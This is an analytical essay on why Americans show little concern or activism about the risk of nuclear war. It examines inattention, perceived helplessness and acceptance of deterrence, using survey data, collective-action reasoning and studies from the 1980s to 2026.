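Each psychological cause suggests a different kind of reminder. A film could supply the vivid example that people lack, while figures broken down by day might reduce numbing. An account of the 1983 false alarm should worry people more if it stresses how easily the officer could have decided otherwise. If people can attend to only a few problems at once, interest in nuclear war should also rise when other crises fade, even if no one says anything new about it.

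People could become more concerned about nuclear war without changing their preferences about nuclear weapons. In that case, inattention would explain why they are calm but not why they support the weapons. Weber suspects that people need to worry about a danger before they act against it, but that worry may not be enough. Even if people did change their minds, the change might not last, because a new crisis would draw their attention away. An experiment that asks for people's opinions right after they watch a film could therefore overstate the effect of a public campaign.

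## The view that people object but see no way to act

On the third view, many people dislike the threat of nuclear war but stay quiet because they don't believe they can change anything. They are like the family on the flood plain that wants a wall but no longer expects the council to build one. Reminding people of the danger may make them more worried without giving them anything useful to do.

In a YouGov survey from late 2025, 69 per cent of Americans said nuclear weapons make the world more dangerous, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nearly half of Americans fear nuclear war within next decade* (2025). But someone could agree with that and still want their own country to keep its weapons while others have them. Support for a specific policy is better evidence that people object. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and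 reported that 77 per cent of Americans favoured a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, which Reagan's government opposed. Yet most people did not write to a politician, give money or even sign a petition.

### What one activist can expect to gain

Suppose a million activists together lower the chance of nuclear war by one percentage point. If they contribute equally, each lowers it by one in a hundred million. Suppose also that one of them would certainly die in such a war and values her life at $13 million, close to the figure American regulators use. Her own effort is then worth 13 cents to her:

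0.01 ÷ 1,000,000 × $13,000,000 = $0.13

That is less than the price of a stamp for a letter to Congress. If the other 999,999 activists campaign without her, she still gets almost the whole percentage point, worth about $130,000 to her, without doing anything. But if all the activists reason this way, none of them will campaign.

The economist Mancur Olson described this problem in 1965. Fisher (1983) explains in *The Nuclear Freeze Movement as Collective Action* that it arises when people get the benefit whether or not they contribute and when no single contribution makes a noticeable difference. Olson concluded that large groups will act only if their members are forced to or get something extra for taking part. For a peace campaigner, that might be friendship or the respect of other campaigners.

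The benefit to everyone is much larger. If the war would kill 500 million people, lowering its chance by one percentage point saves five million lives on average, or five for each of a million activists. Even if an activist valued a stranger's life at only a thousandth of her own, her effort would be worth about $65,000 to her. The collective action problem therefore explains inaction only if people are almost entirely selfish or doubt that a million activists would achieve that much. Doubt seems the more likely explanation for most people, since many give money to strangers.

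The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter discussed nuclear war as a failure of cooperation in essays collected in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). As a remedy he proposed "superrationality", the idea that people who reason alike should expect to reach the same decision, and so should choose as if they were choosing for everyone. By this reasoning, the activist would compare a million campaigners with none, and her effort would be worth $130,000 to her instead of 13 cents. However, other people may not reason as she does, and her decision does not cause theirs.

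### Rational ignorance

An activist also has to work out which policies would make war less likely. That takes time, because even specialists such as Long and Kimball disagree about whether the United States needs more warheads. If her opinion will not affect policy, she gains little by spending a month on the question. Economists call this rational ignorance, an idea associated with Anthony Downs. It implies that people may know little about nuclear weapons because the knowledge would not help them.

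The public knows little about nuclear weapons. In a poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, only 30 per cent of Americans said they were at least somewhat familiar with their country's nuclear weapons policy. GlobeScan's *Global Attitudes toward Nuclear Weapons* found that many people are unsure whether their own country has such weapons, though strong majorities in the United States, China, France, India and the United Kingdom answered correctly. Six in ten Americans told the Chicago Council they were interested in learning more. This doesn't quite fit rational ignorance, though it is easier to express interest than to study the subject.

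The same poll gives reason to doubt that the public has accepted the risk. Fifty-eight per cent said they did not know enough to judge whether nuclear weapons benefit or harm them personally, and people who can't judge this are unlikely to have decided that the risk is worth bearing.

Rational ignorance also makes it harder to tell helplessness from inattention. Lytle and Karl (2020), in *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior*, suggest that people who expect to die in a nuclear war may see little use in thinking about it. If so, they are inattentive because they feel helpless, and reminders of the risk alone will have little lasting effect.

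### Students who expected a war

In the 1980s, two researchers at the University of New Hampshire found that 44 per cent of their students put the chance of nuclear war before 2000 at 50 per cent or more. Eighty-eight per cent did not expect, or did not want, to survive one. More than half were involved in causes such as human rights or the environment, but only 12 per cent in anything directly related to the nuclear arms race. Even if all of that 12 per cent put the chance of war at 50 per cent or more, almost three-quarters of the students who thought war that likely were doing nothing about it.

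The researchers, Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, used decision theory to explain this inaction. They traced it to a sense that individual action does not matter. In simplified form, the value of acting is

(p₀ − p₁) × L − c

where p₀ is the chance of war if a person does nothing, p₁ is the chance if she acts, L is the loss she would suffer in a war, and c is the cost of acting in time or money. If she believes that p₀ and p₁ are equal, the first term is zero, however large L is. A frightening film might make L seem larger, but it would not give her a reason to act. Fuld and Nevin concluded that education about the danger is unlikely to work unless it also gives people a sense of personal efficacy. They added that people may fail to recognise real threats when nothing they do seems to affect the outcome.

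A purely economic explanation based on free-riding can't explain why the students joined campaigns for human rights and the environment but not the one against nuclear weapons. One student's contribution to a human rights campaign is also tiny, and a student would also benefit from a cleaner environment without working for it. The students may have thought that the other campaigns had a better chance of success, as the third view implies, or they may have objected less to nuclear weapons than to pollution.

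### Whether people who feel effective do more

Few people in the 1980s seem to have had much perceived efficacy, the belief that acting would make a difference. According to figures compiled by Bosch and Adams, only 29 per cent of 327 people in a 1984 Finnish survey said they personally could do anything about nuclear war. At Wesleyan University in the United States, 19 of 57 people said the same in 1985.

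Fiske found that antinuclear activists held only slightly stronger opinions than other Americans. The activists differed mainly in thinking about nuclear war more often, typically for several minutes a day, and in believing that citizens could help prevent it. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, believed that nobody could prevent a nuclear war but that they themselves could survive one.

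Nemiroff and McKenzie-Mohr (1992), in *Determinants and Distinguishing Variables of Pro-Disarmament Behavior and Responsible Environmental Behavior*, surveyed 140 adults about the arms race. Activists had more faith in particular tactics and felt more moral responsibility than non-activists, but the two groups did not differ in how much control they thought people had collectively. This suggests that believing in the public's power is not enough, and that people also need to see something specific they can usefully do. The American antinuclear movement has been mostly dormant since the Cold War, according to Heaney (2024) in *Nuclear Weapons, Protest, and American Political Parties, 1944-2020*, so such opportunities may be scarcer now.

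Anspach and Draguljic (2025) cite studies from several decades, including Fox and Schofield (1989), in which people who felt they could make a difference were more likely to join in collective action than people with fatalistic views. This evidence is correlational. Activism may itself make people feel effective, and people who feel effective may differ from fatalists in other ways that also lead them to act.

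Fisher tried directly to change whether people believed they could make a difference. In autumn 1982, shortly before Michigan voted on a nuclear freeze, Fisher wrote to 1,600 people who had signed or circulated the petition to put it on the ballot and asked them to buy a bumper sticker for a dollar or more. Half the letters said that the reader's contribution could make a difference, and the other half said that a single contribution was very unlikely to. Only 31 people bought anything, 14 from the first group and 17 from the second, so the choice of message had no detectable effect.

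Half of the letters also pointed out that everyone would benefit from a freeze whether or not they contributed. If people had not already noticed that they could free-ride, telling them should have reduced sales. But 22 of the buyers had received that version and nine had received the other. Fisher favors the explanation that readers found the more candid letters more credible.

This is weak evidence that efficacy is unimportant. A sentence from an unknown organisation may not change what people believe about their own influence, and 31 buyers are too few to detect a modest effect. Many people also expected the freeze to pass, so a contribution may have seemed unnecessary.

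### Wanting disarmament without expecting it

Surveys that Rendall cites show that Americans and Russians consider disarmament by all nuclear-armed states desirable but doubt that it is feasible, mainly because they expect other countries to obstruct it. In Britain, support for such multilateral disarmament fell from 69 per cent in 1990 to 56 per cent in 2023, still more than twice the support for giving up British weapons unilaterally (Newsio, 2023). In *Findings From An Educational Survey About Nuclear Disarmament*, Faber (2026) describes meeting many people around Boston in summer 2026 who thought nuclear weapons made the world less safe but would never be abolished.

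Such people may not belong under the third view. If they think no safer arrangement is possible, they have accepted the risk. The same person can accept the risk when the question is about abolition, but object and see no way to act when it is about smaller cuts.

The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how the public understands social issues, interviewed people about nuclear weapons for *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (Fond, Volmert and colleagues, 2016). It spoke at length with 20 leaders in technology, finance, the arts and communications, and briefly with 32 people on the streets of Brooklyn and Chicago. Almost all of them hoped for a world without nuclear weapons but treated it as a fantasy. When asked about a peaceful world, one mentioned "unicorns and rainbows". Some said that someone would always hide a few weapons, or that nobody can uninvent them.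 But they generally thought that reductions were possible, if difficult. They sound as if they have accepted the risk when they discuss abolition, but many sound as if they object and feel helpless when they discuss reductions.

Rendall cites research suggesting that people are more likely to consider a problem serious if they believe it has a fairly easy solution. He also describes a study of a Norwegian town where nearly everyone was worried about climate change but most did almost nothing about it, though they were active in other causes. The study's author attributed much of this inaction to a sense of powerlessness.

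### Leaving it to officials and experts

Most of the people FrameWorks interviewed thought that governments and the United Nations should deal with nuclear weapons, and that scientists should deal with nuclear power. One man who wanted the government out of health care thought it should keep control of nuclear technology. This deference may be reasonable, since airline passengers also leave safety to pilots and engineers. But passengers can judge those experts by accident records, and voters have no similar record for deterrence.

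People may defer to the government because they trust it or because they don't think it would listen to them. Trust would be closer to acceptance, while resignation would be closer to the third view. In the Chicago Council's poll, six in ten Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, which suggests that trust has limits. Robert Dahl and Elaine Scarry have argued that these weapons are largely outside democratic control. If so, voters may defer because they have little choice.

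The FrameWorks interviews don't support any single explanation for why the public is quiet. Some participants defended deterrence, others thought the danger had ended with the Cold War, and one of the leaders said disarmament was "so far outside of what I feel I can influence". Fond and colleagues attribute the lack of engagement to low interest and low personal efficacy. The sample was small, and only five of the 52 participants called themselves conservative.

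### Helplessness as an excuse

People may say they are helpless because it sounds better than saying they don't care. Fond and colleagues call leaving the problem to governments a "cognitive escape hatch", because it spares people from thinking about the danger. One participant said he was "absolutely not" worried about a nuclear attack, then said he tried not to think about it.

It is hard to tell from surveys whether people avoid the subject of nuclear war because they feel helpless, or tell themselves they are helpless because they want to avoid it. In 2018 Lytle and Karl asked about 3,500 Americans, in two surveys, whether they avoided news about nuclear threats, preferred to ignore the possibility of an attack, and thought there was little they could do to save their own lives in one. The answers were related closely enough for the researchers to average them into a single measure of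 "apathy". Either explanation would fit this result. The question about helplessness was also about surviving an attack, and someone who expects to die in a nuclear war may still think citizens can prevent one.

People with higher apathy scores were less likely to click on links to more information and less inclined to prepare an emergency kit. But they were slightly more likely to say they would discuss the threat or contact a politician about it, which is odd if the scores measure indifference or despair.

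A better test would be to offer people an easy action and good evidence that it works. If they sincerely feel helpless, more of them should act as the evidence improves, whereas people who are making an excuse should find another reason not to act. Miller and Krosnick did something similar on another subject. A lobbying group sent potential contributors different versions of a letter. The version that stressed an opportunity to change policy increased the number of signed postcards people returned for President Clinton, but not the number of donations. The version that stressed the threat of unwelcome changes increased donations but not postcards. The prospect of success can therefore move some people to act, at least if the action is easy.

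For nuclear weapons, the action might be a call to Congress before a close vote. In Truthout's *Scientists Say Public Engagement and Pressure Are Key to Reducing Nuclear Risks*, the physicist Laura Grego says that constituents rarely question members of Congress about nuclear issues, so even small steps can have an effect. The experiment could also tell people that public pressure influenced every stage of arms control during the Cold War, according to CSIS's *What does the American public think about US nuclear weapons policy*.

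Some people would still refuse to call because they support the weapons, and others because they don't want to make the effort. A secret vote on a specific reduction would help distinguish the two groups, since voting takes little effort and nobody has to justify their choice. People who want to keep the present number of weapons would probably vote against the reduction, while people who object but won't spend an afternoon campaigning would probably vote for it.

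## How worried people are, and why nuclear war ranks low among their priorities

Many Americans tell pollsters that they expect a nuclear war and fear it. YouGov surveyed 1,148 adult citizens between 30 October and 2 November 2025. Forty-six per cent thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years, and 37 per cent thought it unlikely. Sixty-five per cent were very or somewhat concerned about experiencing one themselves. About half thought the chance of nuclear war had grown since 2015, and 9 per cent thought it had shrunk.

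People probably don't mean these answers as forecasts. If "likely" means a chance of at least 50 per cent, someone who gives that answer puts the risk at about 7 per cent a year or more, far above what most arguments about deterrence assume. Verasight's *Nuclear war within three years seems unlikely to half of Americans* reports that 32 per cent of 1,000 Americans surveyed in October 2024 thought a nuclear war likely within three years. On the same reading, they put the risk at more than 20 per cent a year, but hardly anyone lives as though it were that high.

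Party politics also affects the answers. In YouGov's survey, 57 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans thought nuclear war likely. Eighty-eight per cent of Democrats also lacked confidence in Donald Trump's decisions about nuclear weapons, compared with 8 per cent of Republicans. A voter who distrusts the president has some reason to think war more likely, but part of the gap may come from dislike of him.

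All of these respondents were American. People in Poland, Russia or South Korea live much closer to places where a nuclear war might start and hear about the danger from different politicians and news media, so they may answer differently.

### Worry that appears when someone asks

The reported level of worry depends a lot on how pollsters count it. In March 2022, just after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, YouGov found that 69 per cent of Americans were concerned about experiencing a nuclear war. AP-NORC's *Concerns about nuclear weapons* (2022) found that 45 per cent were extremely or very concerned that month that Russia would use nuclear weapons against the United States. The polls asked different questions, and YouGov's figure also includes people who were only somewhat concerned. In the AP-NORC poll, 47 per cent were extremely or very concerned about the United States being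 drawn into a war with Russia, and another 38 per cent were somewhat concerned, so the level of concern could be reported as either 47 or 85 per cent.

Polls can also create some of the worry they measure. Someone who has not thought about nuclear war for months may answer "somewhat concerned" when asked about it in a questionnaire, because the answer seems reasonable and commits her to nothing. Friedman describes a similar pattern for terrorism in *Priorities for Preventive Action*. About half of Americans say they worry that a terrorist will kill someone in their family, but most think this unlikely in the short run, and few name terrorism as the country's main problem.

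In YouGov's survey, 65 per cent of respondents were concerned about experiencing a nuclear war, and 52 per cent said they had not considered what they would do in a nuclear attack. At least 17 per cent must therefore have been concerned without having considered what they would do.

People who worry about nuclear war only when asked can still be sincere, just as a man may forget about his cholesterol between check-ups and worry about it in the doctor's office. This pattern fits the view that people don't pay attention to the risk, but it doesn't rule out that they have accepted it, because a person can fear nuclear war and still believe that nuclear weapons make it less likely. The people most likely to believe this are the 33 per cent who told YouGov that American nuclear weapons make them feel safer. Another 26 per cent said less safe, and 33 per cent said neither.

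Worrying about nuclear war is also different from expecting one. In a 1986 study that Powell (2023) describes in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, Diamond and Bachman analysed surveys of American high-school seniors from 1975 to 1984. They distinguished "nuclear concern", or frequent worry about nuclear war, from "nuclear despair", the belief that humanity will probably be annihilated. The two were uncorrelated. Students who worried more were more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics, while those with more despair were less so.

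If adults are similar, some of the 46 per cent who expect a nuclear war may be quiet because they expect it, as the third view suggests. But the despairing students also tended to feel worthless and dissatisfied with life, so their gloom about nuclear war may have been part of a general unhappiness.

### Naming the country's main problem

George Gallup developed the most-important-problem question in the 1930s. Respondents name what they think is the main problem facing the country, without a list of suggested answers. People who worry about nuclear war may therefore not mention it, either because they think unemployment or crime is a bigger problem or because it doesn't come to mind.

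American concern about nuclear war faded between 1963 and 1980, the period Boyer covers in *From Activism to Apathy*, and then returned. According to Powell, the feeling that nuclear war was imminent peaked in 1982. It was already declining when the decade's two best-known warnings came in late 1983. Carl Sagan's magazine article on nuclear winter appeared on 30 October, and *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, drew 100 million viewers three weeks later. Powell argues that more immediate concerns, such as unemployment, strongly influenced how Americans responded to these warnings.

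Even at such a time, answers to the question could understate people's concern. People answering an open question may not think of a danger that they would pick at once from a list. They may also leave out a threat that concerns the whole world or lies in the future, because the usual wording asks about a problem facing "this country today".

People who leave nuclear war out of their priorities because it seems far off have not necessarily accepted the risk. They may be putting off a problem they still want solved.

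Seeing nuclear war as a distant problem would have been a more natural reason to leave it off a list of priorities in the 1980s than it is now. In a Gallup poll from that period, about half of Americans thought a nuclear war within ten years was fairly or very unlikely. Today, more Americans think one is likely than unlikely. People who expect a nuclear war within ten years can't easily call it a distant problem, but they may still find rent and medical bills more pressing.

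Jon Krosnick, who wrote *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions* (1986) with Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig, later tested the wording of the most-important-problem question with different colleagues, who were mainly interested in climate change. In September 2009, for *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011), they randomly assigned 906 American adults to one of four versions of the question. The table shows the percentage of respondents who gave each answer first.

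| Question | Economy or unemployment | Climate or environment | Nuclear weapons | Peace or war in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Most serious future problem for the world if nobody acts to stop it | 10 | 25 | 2 | 5 |

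The standard question had considerably understated concern about the climate, but had understated concern about nuclear weapons very little. The highest figure for nuclear weapons, 3 per cent, represents about six people. A telephone survey of 1,005 people that November gave similar results, with mentions of nuclear weapons rising from 0 per cent on the standard question to 3 per cent on the last version. Some people who answered "war" may have meant nuclear war, but even if all of them did, the total would not exceed 9 per cent in any version.

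Asking about the future led more people to name climate change. It should have done the same for nuclear war if people had left it out because it belonged to the future. The last version of the question also let people name a danger they expected somebody to prevent, so even a firm believer in deterrence could have chosen nuclear war, but hardly anyone did. Both results suggest that nuclear war was not on most people's minds in 2009.

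But nuclear tensions were relatively low in 2009. The United States and Russia were negotiating New START, and the worst recession in decades dominated the news. More people may have named nuclear war after Russia invaded Ukraine. The figures also can't show how people would have answered these versions of the question in the early 1980s, when the danger was much more prominent.

### One chance in three

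In her 1986 review, Fiske compared the average American to a friend who had cancer. The friend had about a one-in-three chance of dying from it and believed she could do nothing about those odds. If anyone asked, she said she was afraid, but she seldom thought about it and went on with her normal life. Some people called her brave, and others said she was denying reality.

Fiske arrived at similar odds of dying in a nuclear war by combining people's estimates of the chance of a war and the chance that it would kill them. People in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one-third on average, and a Chicago sample put it at one-half. About 70 per cent of Americans rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, up from about 40 per cent in the 1950s, when many still thought that the military could prevent heavy damage. If death in a nuclear war is almost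 certain, the Pittsburgh estimate implies roughly a one-in-three chance of dying in one.

That is about 1 per cent a year over forty years, roughly the share of Americans who die of disease each year. The typical adult worried about nuclear war seldom or relatively little, and most people did nothing about it, though people who believed the risk was this high might be expected to fear it about as much as all diseases together.

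Fiske's respondents may not have believed the odds that their answers imply, because Fiske, not the respondents, did the multiplication. A person who says the chance of war is 50 per cent may only mean that she has no idea. Fiske also found that beliefs about nuclear war had changed remarkably little since 1945, despite great changes in the weapons and in world politics. In a 1954 survey, people put the chance of another world war at about 50–50 and overwhelmingly believed that it would be nuclear.

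The end of the Cold War did not reassure people either. Jenkins-Smith, Herron and Barke (1994), in *Public Perspectives of Nuclear Weapons in the Post-Cold War Environment*, surveyed 1,301 members of the American public, and most thought the new security environment made nuclear war more likely, even though arsenals were then falling faster than ever before. Most of the 1,155 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists and most of the 1,226 technical staff at national laboratories in the study agreed, so ignorance alone does not explain the public's view. Kause and colleagues, by contrast, write that the perceived risk stayed lower for decades after the Cold War and rose sharply with the war in Ukraine. But their source is the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose specialists may have seen the period differently from the public.

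The way people pictured nuclear war may help explain why they felt so little. When researchers asked them to describe it, they gave about twice as much abstract content as concrete, and they spoke more about ruined buildings than about injured people, whereas Hiroshima survivors speak almost entirely about human suffering. This fits the idea of psychic numbing. Antinuclear activists had more concrete images, of people screaming and miles of rubble, but Fiske thinks this was because they thought about the subject so often. If so, giving other people the same images might not make them think about it as often.

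The film *The Day After* showed millions of people images of nuclear war at once. Viewers spent more time thinking about nuclear war afterwards, but the effect faded within several weeks. People who hadn't watched the film also reported thinking about it more, so the publicity probably mattered more than the film itself.

Fiske also describes preliminary research that sorted people by how they coped with the threat. "Deterrentists" thought nuclear war moderately probable and reported some worry. "Altruistic fatalists" thought it quite possible but impossible to prevent, and reported little anxiety. "Romanticists" trusted in human goodness to prevent it and hardly thought about it, while "disarmists" thought and worried about it most. The deterrentists may have accepted the risk, and the fatalists resemble people who see no way to act. The romanticists are harder to classify because they gave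 the subject little thought but had a reason, though a poor one, for their calm.

Fiske's own explanation is closest to the third view. She argues that people who stay calm and inactive are not irrational if they are right that acting would make no difference, and that nobody really knows whether they are right. She also warns researchers who are alarmed about nuclear war not to assume that everybody else is secretly alarmed too. The same caution applies to people who find deterrence convincing and assume that the quiet public agrees with them.

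### Nuclear war among 100 risks

Friedman wanted to know why Americans' priorities seem so unrelated to how many people each danger kills. Many scholars blame ignorance and bias. If they are right, people should misjudge how deadly the dangers are, and these misjudgements should shape what they want the government to do.

Friedman tested this with 3,000 Americans and 100 life-threatening risks, from cancer to extraterrestrials. Each respondent made 60 comparisons. In each one, they saw two risks chosen at random and said which was worse by one of nine measures, such as how many Americans it had killed in the previous year. A risk's score on a measure is the share of its comparisons in which respondents picked it as the worse risk, so the average score is always 50 per cent. This method forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything a top priority.

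Respondents judged fairly well how many deaths each risk causes. The correlation between the perceived and actual numbers of deaths was 0.82, and people answered 72 per cent of the comparisons about deaths correctly. But these judgements had little to do with how they wanted the government to spend money. Terrorism, for example, ranked third for spending but 51st for deaths. Their priorities depended much more on how unfair they thought a risk was to its victims and how responsible they thought the government was for reducing it.

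Nuclear war's results were very uneven.

| Which of two risks... | Rank of nuclear war out of 100 | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| the government has more responsibility for reducing | 1 | 86% |
| could do more harm in a particularly disastrous year | 5 | 72% |
| worries respondents more | 7 | 73% |
| is more unfair to the people it harms | 11 | 70% |
| the government should spend more in total to reduce | 21 | 66% |
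| should get an extra $1 billion | 27 | 62% |
| is more likely to get worse | 31 | 61% |
| did more harm to Americans last year | 96 | 15% |
| killed more Americans last year | 98 | 11% |

A rank of 21st out of 100 is not especially low. Respondents gave nuclear war a higher priority than climate change (38th) or car accidents (48th). But a danger that most people rank 21st would almost never come up on the most-important-problem question, which records only what people put first and also covers the economy, health care and everything else. People can therefore be fairly concerned about nuclear war even if almost no one names it in answer to that question.

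One weakness of the method for nuclear war is that the questions about harm and deaths covered only the previous year. No American died in a nuclear war that year, so respondents were right to put it near the bottom on those questions, but the danger lies in future years. If a nuclear war would kill half of all Americans, about 165 million people, then a risk of 0.1 per cent a year means an average of 165,000 deaths a year. A risk of 1 per cent means 1.65 million, more than twice as many as die of cancer. The question about a disastrous year partly fills this gap, but it doesn't cover how likely such a year is, and none of the nine measures combines the size of a disaster with its probability.

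Friedman's statistical model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In the model, a risk's priority for spending rises by 0.11 points for each extra point of perceived harm, 0.41 for each point of unfairness, 0.34 for each point of government responsibility and 0.18 for each point of expected growth. Using only these four measures, and starting from the average score of 50, one would predict for nuclear war

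50 + 0.11 × (15 − 50) + 0.41 × (70 − 50) + 0.34 × (86 − 50) + 0.18 × (61 − 50) ≈ 69

The actual score was 66. The low harm rating takes away only about four points. If people had thought nuclear war was as harmful as cancer, which scored 86 for harm, its priority would have risen by about eight points, moving it from 21st to about seventh.

This counts against the idea that people would demand action if they understood how much harm nuclear war could do. But the calculation leaves out the rest of the model, and the model describes correlations, so it can't show what would happen if people changed their minds. The model is also based mostly on diseases, accidents and crimes. The value people place on avoiding those harms may be a poor guide to how they would treat a danger that could kill half the country in a day.

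Respondents ranked nuclear war first for government responsibility but 21st for spending, and each of the three views can explain the difference. Friedman sees no contradiction in believing that the government has a special duty to maintain nuclear defences and wanting it to spend less on the arsenal. Someone who held both positions might well have accepted the risk. Others may think the government could reduce the danger but doubt that more money would help. Friedman grants that people may give a problem low priority because they think nothing can feasibly be done about it, and says this belief is virtually impossible to separate from the priority itself. Helplessness could therefore be lowering the spending score undetected.

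The spending question is also ambiguous for nuclear war. Money "to reduce" cancer pays for treatment and research, but money to reduce the risk of nuclear war could pay for more missiles, a missile shield, or diplomats and inspectors, depending on what the respondent thinks prevents wars.

Answers to the question about worry give some support to the inattention view. Nuclear war ranked seventh out of 100 items when Friedman asked people about it directly, though hardly anyone mentioned it unprompted in the 2009 surveys. But those surveys asked for the country's main problem, which is a much harder test than ranking above items such as hernias and bicycle accidents.

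### A danger from another era

The FrameWorks interviews from 2016 give a better idea of why people ranked nuclear war low. Fond and colleagues found that participants immediately associated the word "nuclear" with danger and often mentioned Hiroshima, and concluded that awareness was not the problem. But that awareness did not always extend to the danger today. Many participants thought the threat had largely ended with the Cold War, and one said it had been "frighteningly easy" to forget that the weapons exist.

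When the interviewer asked one participant how nuclear disarmament compared with a handful of causes that included student debt and gay marriage, the participant laughed and ranked it 20th. Several put other issues first because they wanted to spend their time on problems that affect daily life and that they could do something about. Others said that only a terrible event would bring serious action, which gave them little reason to act before then.

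Participants who saw a present danger mostly worried about terrorists and the leaders of countries such as North Korea and Iran, whom they described as irrational. This belief can make people feel helpless, as can the belief that politicians don't listen, but for a different reason. If the people who threaten nuclear war are irrational, neither treaties nor deterrence will stop them, and voters have little to ask for.

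People may accept the risk of nuclear war because they believe in deterrence, even if they don't know the term. Only 40 per cent of Americans told the Chicago Council on Global Affairs that they were at least somewhat familiar with the concept, but one participant defended it without needing the word, comparing it to leaving a sleeping bear alone because poking it could get you killed.

Fond and colleagues were writing for campaigners who want disarmament, and they treat belief in deterrence as an obstacle that better messages might overcome. Someone who thinks the public has accepted the risk could conclude from the same interviews that people are quiet because they believe in deterrence. The interviews aren't enough to tell which interpretation is better, because the researchers didn't test whether arguments against deterrence would change participants' minds.

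At least one participant ranked disarmament below education because "it's already trending the right way" and could be left alone, which is neither acceptance of the risk nor despair about it. That was a fair description in 2016, when the number of usable warheads was still falling. The number has risen every year since 2017, so anyone who was calm for that reason should become more concerned on learning of the increase.

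## What people want done with the weapons, and how information changes their answers

Two polls in early 2026 gave very different impressions of what Americans want. In January, four weeks before New START expired, YouGov polled 1,000 registered voters for ReThink Media and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which both support arms control. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits* reports that 91 per cent wanted a new agreement with Russia that would keep or lower the existing limits. Verasight's *More Americans support expanding the nuclear arsenal than oppose it* (2026) reports on a March poll of 1,000 adults. In answer to a question about China, 40 per cent supported a larger American arsenal and 32 per cent opposed one.

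| | January | March |
|---|---|---|
| Gist of the question | Should the United States negotiate a new deal with Russia, either to keep the present limits or to reduce both arsenals further? | Experts expect China to pass 1,000 nuclear weapons by 2030. Given that, should the United States expand its own arsenal? |
| Answers | Reduce further 57%, keep the limits 34% | Support 40%, oppose 32%, neutral 20%, the rest unsure |

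If both samples represent the same public, at least 31 per cent of Americans would give both answers, since 91 and 40 add up to 131. The 57 per cent who want fewer weapons and the 40 per cent who want more could be entirely different people, since together they make up less than 100 per cent. But if they are, nearly everyone who wants to keep the present limits would also have to want a larger arsenal.

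Someone who mainly wants the United States not to fall behind could sincerely say yes to both questions without contradicting themselves. The January question was about an agreement that would bind Russia as well as the United States. The March question was about China, a rival that no treaty restrains, and it did not include a treaty with China as an alternative.

The wording of the March question probably made a difference too, because it gave China's expected total but not the American one. A thousand warheads would be a little over a quarter of the 3,700 in the American military stockpile, but a respondent who didn't know this could easily think China was about to overtake the United States.

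The January result has its own weakness, because negotiating sounds reasonable and respondents give up nothing by supporting it. Many of the voters had probably not thought about the treaty before. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which sponsored the poll, concedes in *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?* that few people knew New START was expiring. Answers also differed by party. Further reductions appealed to 72 per cent of Democrats but only 43 per cent of Republicans, and another 45 per cent of Republicans preferred to keep the existing limits.

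Most people don't seem to feel strongly about the size of the arsenal. In March, 20 per cent strongly supported expanding it, 20 per cent strongly opposed expanding it, and the other 60 per cent supported or opposed it only somewhat, were neutral or didn't know. A slightly different question might have changed many of their answers.

When the question stays the same, though, the answers are fairly stable. The University of Oklahoma has put the same questions to about 2,000 Americans in most years since the mid-2000s, and CSIS reports that the averages have changed little. Average support for a treaty banning nuclear tests stays between 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. People want slightly more spending on keeping existing weapons safe and reliable, and about the same as now on developing new ones. Steady averages can hide individuals who change their minds in opposite directions, but they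 suggest that the 2026 polls differed because of their questions, not because the public mood changed between January and March.

A follow-up question can help show what people mean. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) gives the example of surveys about Hiroshima, in which some Americans say their country should have staged a demonstration explosion first. That answer doesn't show whether they would have bombed a city if the demonstration had failed. Similarly, a pollster could ask people who want a larger arsenal whether they would still want one if China agreed to a limit.

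### Opinions after a briefing

Researchers at the University of Maryland surveyed 2,264 registered voters to find out what people would want if they knew more about nuclear weapons (Kull, Gallagher and colleagues, *Americans on Nuclear Weapons*, 2019). A polling company had recruited the voters at random by telephone and mail. They read a short factual briefing, rated arguments for and against each policy, and then said what the government should do. Experts who favoured the Trump administration's nuclear policy and experts who wanted more restraint both checked the text beforehand. The survey took 25 to 30 minutes, and some questions went to only half of the sample, according to the questionnaire (University of Maryland, *Survey on Nuclear Weapons Policy*, 2019).

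After the briefing, 47 per cent of them said the American arsenal was bigger than they had expected, and 12 per cent said it was smaller.

| Policy | Found the case for it convincing | Found the case against it convincing | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep having arms control treaties with Russia | 69% | 45% | 83% |
| Extend New START | 84% | 44% | 82% |
| Stay in the INF Treaty | 68% | 65% | 66% |
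| Keep enough weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack | 85% | 50% | 85% |
| Phase out land-based missiles | 70% | 68% | 61% |

Many respondents found both sides convincing. On the INF Treaty, 68 per cent found one side's case convincing and 65 per cent the other's, so at least 33 per cent were convinced by both. Yet respondents still supported treaties after hearing arguments that they restrict the United States and reward Russian cheating. Seventy-two per cent of Trump voters wanted to extend New START.

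The briefed voters also firmly supported nuclear deterrence. They had read the argument that using nuclear weapons is immoral and impractical, and that America could punish an attacker with conventional forces alone. Half found this convincing, but 85 per cent still wanted a nuclear force that could survive a surprise attack and strike back. Asked how many weapons would have to survive, the median respondent said 1,000. That figure is hard to interpret because some people may have been thinking of the whole arsenal and others only of deployed long-range weapons.

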